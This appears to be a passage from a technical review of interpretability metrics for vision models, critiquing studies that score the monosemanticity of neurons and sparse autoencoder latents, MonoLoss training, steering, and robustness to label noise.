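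FMS and the Jensen–Shannon score can use labels other than object classes. With colour labels, both could score the latent for blue as monosemantic. But like Network Dissection, they depend on which labels exist.

### Language models as judges

A language model can recognise concepts that aren't on any list of labels. *From Weights to Concepts*, from March 2026, uses GPT-5-mini to rate coherence on a 1-to-5 scale. The paper studies CLIP's attention heads, which move information between parts of an image. It finds the directions in which each head writes most strongly and represents each direction as a combination of words and phrases from a dictionary of about 1.35 million.

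One direction gets the phrases "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which all involve pairs. A latent with this meaning would probably have a low MS because pictures of comedians and of credit cards look quite different, but a language model can identify the common theme.

The weakness is that GPT-5-mini rates the list of words, not the direction or the images that match it, and the algorithm that builds the list favours coherence. The algorithm scores each new word by adding two terms. One measures how well the word matches the part of the direction that earlier words leave unexplained, and the other measures how similar the word is to those already on the list. A high rating therefore partly reflects the similarity term.

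*From Weights to Concepts* compares ways of choosing the words that describe a direction. Without the similarity term, the word lists reproduce the directions well but are less coherent. Taking the words closest to a direction gives very coherent lists that capture only a narrow part of it. The directions are identical in every case, so the rating can change without any change in how monosemantic they are. The rating means little without a measure of how well each list reproduces the original direction, so the paper reports both.

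In another test from the paper, a vision-language model rates how well the words match the images whose embeddings are most similar to each direction. This test is closer to what MS measures, although a broad enough description can fit a varied set of images.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) evaluate neurons using image captions. They train a three-layer network on CLIP embeddings with a forward-forward method, in which each layer has its own objective and no error signal passes back from later layers. Each neuron belongs to a group for one broad category of images. GPT-5.4-mini captions the twenty images that activate a neuron most, then proposes one sentence describing what they have in common. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash then decide separately whether each caption contains the proposed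 concept.

On average, the concept appears in 82.9% of a neuron's captions according to GPT-5.4-mini, and 82.4% according to Gemini-3-Flash. These results are weaker evidence of monosemanticity than they appear, because they cover only neurons that had already passed a similarity test. Tang and colleagues first computed the average CLIP similarity of each neuron's top twenty images and kept the neurons with the highest values. Images with high CLIP similarity tend to have similar captions, so high percentages were likely from the start.

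Such a selection can hide many low scores. For example, if 100 of 1,000 neurons have a caption score of 0.83 and the other 900 have a score of 0.30, the average is 0.35. If CLIP similarity picks out the 100 good ones, the reported average is 0.83, whatever the other 900 scored. The selection also leaves out the low-similarity neurons, so we can't test whether their captions match less well. Pach and colleagues avoided this problem in their user study by choosing pairs with both small and large differences in MS.

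It is also unclear how many neurons were selected. Twenty from each of three layers, on two datasets, would make 120, but the results cover 430.

The two judges agree on 91.0% of the captions, but each says yes to about 83% of them, and two judges who did so at random would agree 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.687, a reasonable level of agreement about the captions. However, both judges read captions written by one model and check an explanation that the same model derived from those captions, so neither would notice a detail that the captions leave out.

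The test would be harder if it included captions of other images. A concept such as "an object in the foreground" fits almost any photograph, and the score doesn't penalise it. For SAEs on language models, Cui and colleagues use a score that does penalise vague concepts. One model summarises what a latent's top examples share, and another uses the summary to predict whether further examples activate the latent. If the summary is vague, the second model wrongly predicts activation for examples that don't activate the latent. Standard SAEs on the twelve layers of a small language model score between 71.6% and 79.5% on this test. One could also run this test on images, with neurons chosen at random.

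### Clusters, names and chance

Gupta and Kumar's Polysemanticity Index, from August 2025, is meant to identify a feature's separate meanings. They applied it to neurons in ResNet-50. For each neuron, they used CLIP to embed the fifty image patches that activated it most, then split the patches into two to five clusters. The index has three parts.

The geometric part measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, let a be the average distance to other patches in its cluster and b the average distance to patches in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is

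(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the neuron's score is the average over its patches, using the number of clusters that gives the highest value. If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, the invented latent for koalas and fire engines has an a of 0.20 and a b of 0.95, so its score is 0.79.

The label part measures how much a patch's cluster reveals about its class, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (clusters and classes match exactly). For the naming part, Gupta and Kumar compare each cluster's average embedding with 1,602 text prompts. They subtract the second-best match score from the best and average this gap over the clusters. A large gap is supposed to mean that each cluster has one clear name.

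Any set of patches gets some score on each part by chance. To correct for this, Gupta and Kumar compute each part on twenty randomised versions of the data and express the real score as the number of standard deviations z above the random average. They convert it to a value between 0 and 1,

1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and multiply the three values. A result at chance level on all three parts gives 0.5³, or 0.125.

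The correction can't work as described for the geometric part. The random versions come from applying a random rotation to all fifty embeddings of a neuron. But a rotation R leaves every dot product unchanged, (Rx)·(Ry) = x·y, so all lengths and distances stay the same. The random average should therefore equal the real score, except for small differences caused by the clustering algorithm's random starting points. The geometric part should be about 0.5 for most neurons, including those with perfectly separated clusters.

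The reported results are very different. In the later of the two layers Gupta and Kumar studied, the geometric part alone separates real neurons from randomised ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen randomised one. They attribute this result to the rotations destroying the geometric structure, but they also say that rotations preserve distances. Perhaps their code rotates each embedding separately, which would scatter the patches in random directions. That comparison would be too easy, because even a neuron that responds only to dog faces has patches with more structure than fifty random directions. A better comparison would draw random points from a single cloud with the same centre and spread as the real patches, and test whether the real patches divide more cleanly than the random points.

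The formula for the naming part never compares the clusters' names with each other, so two clusters could both match "dog" clearly and still get a high score. The prompts also put each of 267 concepts into six phrasings. Unless the phrasings are combined first, a cluster's two best matches may be the same concept in different words, and the gap between them would then measure the effect of the wording. When Gupta and Kumar recomputed this part with another CLIP text encoder, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.21.

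The complete index separates real neurons from randomised ones with an AUROC of 0.987 in the later layer, but this doesn't show that it separates polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones. Its rankings are also sensitive to the number of patches. The ranking from forty patches has a correlation of just 0.42 with the original ranking from fifty.

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters matter to the neuron. For ten high-scoring neurons, they replaced the most activating patch in an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But if a neuron responds to two things, a patch showing the other one should also activate it strongly. The drop might mean that the activation also depends on the rest of the image, in which case the neuron doesn't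 simply detect two independent things.

### Does monosemanticity rise or fall with depth?

In ResNet-50, neurons in the later layer have a higher Polysemanticity Index than those in the earlier one, with the later layer's median above the earlier layer's 75th percentile. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth as the network packs more concepts into fewer neurons. By contrast, CLIP's SAE latents seem to become more monosemantic with depth, since their average MS is higher in the late layers.

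These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different units in different models. An SAE can separate concepts that the neurons mix, so neurons could become more polysemantic with depth while the latents become less so. The MS of CLIP's original neurons stays at the baseline in every layer, so it can't show whether those neurons become more polysemantic with depth.

Even on the same features, MS and the Polysemanticity Index could rise together. Suppose a feature in an early layer responds to various textures, and one in a later layer responds to koalas and fire engines. The early feature has a low MS because its images differ, and a low index because they don't form clear clusters. The later feature has a higher MS, because half of its image pairs are very similar, and a higher index.

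Part of the trend in ResNet-50 may also come from how easy the features are to label. High-scoring neurons in the earlier layer respond to textures and patterns such as fur and latticework, while those in the later layer respond to things like dog faces and car wheels. Object classes and CLIP's text encoder should fit the later layer's features better, which would raise the label and naming parts even if the number of meanings per neuron stayed the same.

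*From Weights to Concepts* reports a similar difficulty in CLIP. Over the last four layers, the coherence ratings of its word lists rise, and the lists reproduce the directions more accurately. The paper suggests that its dictionary consists mainly of high-level concepts, which suit later layers, and that the step that compares directions with words fits the last layer best. Both would make the scores rise with depth even if the directions were equally monosemantic at every layer.

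A direct comparison could use both MS and a corrected Polysemanticity Index to score neurons and SAE latents from the same layers of one model. If both MS and the index rose for the neurons, that would suggest tighter but still separate clusters. If MS rose and the index fell, each feature would more likely be settling on one kind of image.

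## Can models be trained for a higher score, and does that make features more useful?

In February 2026, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues introduced MonoLoss, a training objective that rewards a high MonoSemanticity score (MS) directly.

Training for monosemanticity predates MonoLoss. In 2022, Jermyn and colleagues noticed that their more monosemantic toy models had moderately negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input is strong, and they used this to build highly monosemantic networks. Photographs have no list of true features, so MonoLoss relies on a scoring encoder instead.

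### How MonoLoss works

Each training step uses a batch of 2,048 images. The algorithm computes every latent's MS within the batch, averages the scores, and adds the shortfall from 1 to the usual objective:

L_mono = 1 − (average batch MS of the active latents)
L = L_base + λ L_mono

If three latents have batch scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, L_mono is 0.5. L_base is the SAE's ordinary objective, and the weight λ sets how much reconstruction quality training can trade for a higher score. The extra term adds only about 4% to training time because of the single-pass formula.

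A batch gives only a rough estimate of each latent's score because each latent fires on few images. With 64 of 8,192 latents active per image, an average latent fires on 16 images in a batch. A perfect detector of one ImageNet class would fire on about two images, or one pair. When no pair has any weight, the algorithm leaves the latent out of the average.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP2 (the successor to SigLIP) and a vision transformer (ViT) trained with class labels. They used four types of SAE and two datasets, and trained each of the 24 combinations with and without MonoLoss. The table shows their ImageNet results for two of the SAE types, listing the value without MonoLoss first.

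| SAE | Model | Mean MS | R² | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | CLIP | 0.44 → 0.60 | 84.6% → 84.0% | 0.14 → 0.46 |
| BatchTopK | SigLIP2 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 84.6% → 84.8% | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| BatchTopK | ViT | 0.25 → 0.65 | 78.7% → 76.3% | 0.15 → 0.72 |
| TopK | CLIP | 0.47 → 0.55 | 81.7% → 81.9% | 0.16 → 0.25 |
| TopK | SigLIP2 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 65.1% → 64.7% | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| TopK | ViT | 0.24 → 0.48 | 80.9% → 81.1% | 0.13 → 0.43 |

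MS rose in 23 of the 24 combinations. The exception was an SAE with a simple sparsity penalty on SigLIP2, whose MS fell from 0.410 to 0.406. SAEs of that type also lost the most reconstruction accuracy, up to five points of R². Most of the others lost little.

Training for MS is expected to raise MS, so class purity, which uses labels instead of embeddings, is a better check. Class purity rose in all twelve combinations of model and SAE type. The largest gain was from 0.152 to 0.723, for the BatchTopK SAE on the ViT.

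### Which encoder supplies the similarities?

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues do not name the scoring encoder for the SAE experiments, but each SAE seems to have been scored with the model it was trained on. Without MonoLoss, the BatchTopK latents from CLIP and from the ViT have almost the same class purity, yet their mean MS on ImageNet is 0.44 and 0.25, respectively. A single encoder would probably have given them closer scores. CLIP is very unlikely to have been that encoder, because even CLIP's original neurons score about 0.48 when scored with CLIP. DINOv2 is also unlikely, since Pach and colleagues' latents averaged only 0.07 with it at a similar sparsity limit.

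If this is right, the largest purity gain is also the least independent of the training reward. The ViT learned to separate images by class label, so images of one class should lie close together in its embeddings. Rewarding latents for similarity in that space is close to rewarding them for matching classes, which is what purity measures. CLIP was not trained on those labels, so its smaller rise in purity, from 0.144 to 0.462, is better evidence.

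### Ways to raise the score

When a measure becomes a training target, training can raise it in ways that have little to do with its purpose. Training can raise MS in at least two such ways.

A latent can raise its score by firing on fewer and more uniform images. Suppose a latent fires equally on 20 close-up images of koalas and 30 images of koalas in the distance. Any two close-ups have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has 0.6, so the latent scores 0.65. If it stops firing on the distant koalas, its score rises to 0.9, but it now misses more than half of the koala images. Another latent can fire on those images instead, so R² doesn't have to fall.

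A latent can also follow the scoring encoder's own clusters, including mistaken ones. If CLIP is the scoring encoder, separating dogs that face left from dogs that face right would raise the score very little, and mixing real iPods with an apple labelled "iPod" would lower it only a little.

There are signs of the first problem. As Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues increased λ, the scores of most latents rose, but the lowest-ranking ones dropped to zero. On SigLIP2, nearly 40% of the latents scored zero at the largest λ they plotted, several times the value used for the results in the table. The reported mean MS includes these zeros, so inactive latents don't inflate it. Class purity covers only active latents, so it could rise just because bad ones become inactive. But this can't explain the ViT's gain, since very few of its latents dropped to zero.

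The purity figures suggest that the latents are narrower. Each class has 50 validation images, so a latent with a purity of at least 0.5 can fire on at most 100 images. For the average purity to reach 0.723, at least 45% of the active latents must fire this rarely. But if each image still activated 64 latents, the average latent would fire on 391 images. Either the remaining latents fire far more often, or images now activate fewer latents.

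TopK SAEs offer a rough control because they keep exactly 64 latents active per image, so their latents can't all become rarer. Their purity still rose, which suggests that MonoLoss does more than silence latents. The gains were smaller than with BatchTopK, especially on CLIP (0.09 against 0.32). However, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues chose λ separately for each combination, so MonoLoss was not weighted equally in the two types.

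The example images are encouraging but hard to compare. The latent that had drifted from polar bears to sports and food now responds mostly to bears at every strength. Most of the other examples pair different latents with the same MS rank, such as one for ferns without MonoLoss and one for noodle soup with it. Pictures of noodle soup may simply look more alike than pictures of ferns. Among the BatchTopK examples with MonoLoss, jellyfish appear at ranks 9 and 46, and cats at ranks 145 and 392. This could mean training gives several latents to subjects that easily score well, which neither MS nor class purity would penalise.

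Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report no test with human observers. They acknowledge that MS depends on the quality of the embeddings and suggest combining several encoders in future. It would be simpler to train with CLIP's similarities and then score the latents with DINOv2. If most of the gain over the baseline remained under DINOv2, the latents would not just be following CLIP's clusters.

To test whether MonoLoss only makes latents fire less often, one could take an ordinary SAE and raise each latent's cutoff until it fires as often as its MonoLoss counterpart. Weighting images by activation already raises the purity of ordinary latents, so a higher cutoff should raise it too. If the MonoLoss latents were still much purer, the training would have done more than make them fire less often. People could then try to locate or describe both kinds of latent, using weakly activating images as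 well as strongly activating ones.

### MonoLoss in fine-tuning

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used MonoLoss while fine-tuning two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B/32. Here they do name the encoder used to compute image similarities, a frozen copy of CLIP ViT-B/32. The CLIP classifier was therefore trained using similarities from its own version before fine-tuning.

The first attempt applied MonoLoss directly to the model's last layer, but the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. Adding a linear layer before the classifier and applying the loss there solved the problem.

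On ImageNet, the largest of the four weights raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.34% to 80.93%, the 0.6% gain that the paper highlights. With the other three weights, its accuracy was slightly below the baseline. CLIP gained at most 0.07 points on ImageNet. The improvements were most consistent on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, where every weight raised both models' accuracy by between 0.07 and 0.43 points. On CIFAR-10, the best gain was 0.17 points, or 17 of the 10,000 test images. MonoLoss therefore seems not to harm accuracy, but gains this small need repeated runs to confirm them.

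The effect on individual neurons is much larger. In ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, one high-ranking neuron without MonoLoss fired on 2,837 images of frogs, ships, aeroplanes and other things, while the neuron of the same rank with MonoLoss fired on 73 images, and the examples show horses. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 horses in its test set and 5,000 in its training set, so this neuron misses at least 93% of them. If it fires, the image probably shows a horse, but if it doesn't, we learn almost nothing about whether the image shows one.

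### Steering a model's answers

Changing a latent and watching what the model does is a more direct test of usefulness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues tried this on LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through CLIP's vision encoder. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with an expansion factor of 64 on patch vectors from layer 22 and inserted it between the vision encoder and the language model. To steer the model, they set one latent to a chosen value at every patch, rebuilt the vectors with the SAE's decoder, and passed them to the language model.

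In one example, they gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a latent for pencils, the poem included attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. Negative values had the opposite effect. As they lowered the value of a latent for knives, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still describing the strawberries and the cutting board.

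For a larger test, they asked LLaVA to say in exactly one word what the image showed. They then used CLIP to compare that word with the sixteen images that most activated the steered latent.

| Comparison | Average CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| ImageNet picture and a random class name | 0.185 |
| White image, no steering | 0.212 |
| White image, one latent set to 100 | 0.259 |
| ImageNet images, no steering | 0.211 |
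| ImageNet images, one latent set to 100 | 0.263 |
| ImageNet picture and its correct class name | 0.283 |

Steering closes about half of the distance between the two reference levels (0.047 out of 0.098 for the white image). Pach and colleagues understate the improvement by giving it as about 22% of that range, when 22% is the increase relative to the unsteered score of 0.212. Steering a single latent is often enough to change how the language model describes the image.

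The score again comes from CLIP, which also supplies the vision encoder being tested. If CLIP fails to distinguish two subjects, the same error could affect both the steered answer and the score. A person could instead check whether the word names something in the latent's top images.

Pach and colleagues say that MS helps to select latents for precise steering, but they did not select latents by MS in their test. They steered the first 1,000 latents on the white image and the first ten on 1,000 ImageNet images, and the preprint reports averages without showing whether latents with a higher MS steer better. The order of the latents isn't arbitrary either, since all of these come from the first block of the Matryoshka SAE, whose training favours general concepts.

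Even a correlation between MS and steering success would need careful interpretation, because latents with mixed top images can't score as high on steering, however strongly they control the model. Suppose a latent has eight koalas and eight fire engines among its top images, and steering it makes LLaVA answer "koala". The word fits only half of the images, so its average similarity to them would be about 0.234 at the reference levels. A fairer comparison would also steer CLIP's original neurons and random directions at the same strength, and record how often the answer names something unrelated to the latent.

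### Deleting a concept

Filus and Pokuciński related MS to the effect of an intervention. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's latents to recognise the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet. For each class, they set the N latents with the largest classifier weights to zero and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. They did not use MS or their own score, TMS, to choose the latents.

They then correlated the average drop in accuracy with the average score across the 18 SAEs trained on each model.

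| Latents removed | DINOv3, MS | DINOv3, TMS | CLIP, MS | CLIP, TMS | BLIP2, MS | BLIP2, TMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

When Filus and Pokuciński removed only a few latents, accuracy fell more for SAEs with higher scores. They conclude that more monosemantic SAEs allow more effective interventions. For CLIP, the correlations fade when they remove 16 or 32 latents. They attribute this partly to the poor accuracy of CLIP's classifiers at K = 10, since a classifier that starts at 60% has less accuracy to lose.

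The sparsity limit, K, could explain much of this more simply. Removing one latent removes a tenth of an image's active latents when K is 10, but less than a sixtieth when K is 64. A small K also tends to raise MS and TMS. SAEs with a small K could therefore have both higher scores and larger drops even if the meaning of individual latents made no difference. Comparing SAEs with the same K would help, but the experiment has only six of those per model. A better design would compare high-scoring and low-scoring latents within one SAE, matched for their weight in the classifier.

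The results also give little reason to prefer either score. With 18 SAEs, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.89, which easily includes 0.78. TMS does look better for CLIP at four latents. Filus and Pokuciński attribute its advantage to CLIP's anisotropy, but a component shared by all embeddings would not change this correlation, just as it does not change the ranking of latents.

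Accuracy on the target class also doesn't show whether deleting a concept harms other classes. Removing a latent for animals in general might make the classifier much worse at koalas, but also at dogs. Removing a useful latent for koalas would lower accuracy on koalas without affecting accuracy on the other 99 classes.

### Noisy labels and noisy images

Monosemantic features might also make a classifier more robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Interpretability* with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on unlabelled images. They compared its ordinary features with the latents of an SAE and with the features of a version of the network constrained to non-negative outputs during training. They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features after replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones.

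They measured semantic consistency instead of MS. This measure includes all the images that activate a feature, so here it amounts to class purity. The table gives the results for a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Features | Semantic consistency | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 66.8% | 34.5% |
| SAE latents | 7.2% | 66.1% | 45.7% |
| Non-negative | 12.3% | 66.8% | 48.1% |

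A model can learn from labels that are 90% wrong if the errors are spread evenly, because the correct label still appears 10% of the time and each of the 99 wrong ones only about 0.9%. The three sets of features perform about equally well with correct labels, but the more consistent ones do much better with noisy labels. The order was the same on CIFAR-100 at 90% noise (35.4%, 38.0% and 45.0%). The gaps were smaller when the noise was in the images. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, accuracy was 28.9% for the ordinary features, 30.7% for SAE latents and 33.3% for the non-negative features.

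Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of wrong labels with a tiny model. Two concepts have strengths x₁ and x₂, and the label marks which is stronger. A monosemantic feature records x₁ alone, and a polysemantic one records x₁ − x₂. With correct labels, the polysemantic feature separates the classes better because it uses both concepts. Wrong labels mix some examples of each class into the other, which spreads out the feature's values within each class. The spread grows more when the classes were further apart, so wrong labels weaken the polysemantic feature's separation more. In the paper's analysis, the monosemantic feature separates the classes at least as well once a quarter of the labels are wrong.

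It is less clear whether monosemanticity causes the gain in real networks. In a dataset with 100 equally common classes, a feature that is active on every image has a consistency of exactly 1.0%, so the ordinary features' score may only reflect their density. Both alternatives are sparse as well as more consistent, and sparsity alone could stop a linear classifier from fitting wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that correctly classified images had more consistent leading features than misclassified ones. That fits their account, but easily recognised classes may simply have both purer features and fewer errors.

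*MonoQPM* (2026) splits the features of an interpretable image classifier into separate concepts and judges a split by whether it makes the classifier more useful as a conformal predictor. A conformal predictor returns a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and a smaller set is more useful at the same level of reliability. By this test, even simple hierarchical clustering improved on the original features, and *MonoQPM*'s own method did better than clustering. The test needs no scoring encoder, but it evaluates a whole set of features at once, so it can't replace MS for choosing which of 50,000 latents to look at.
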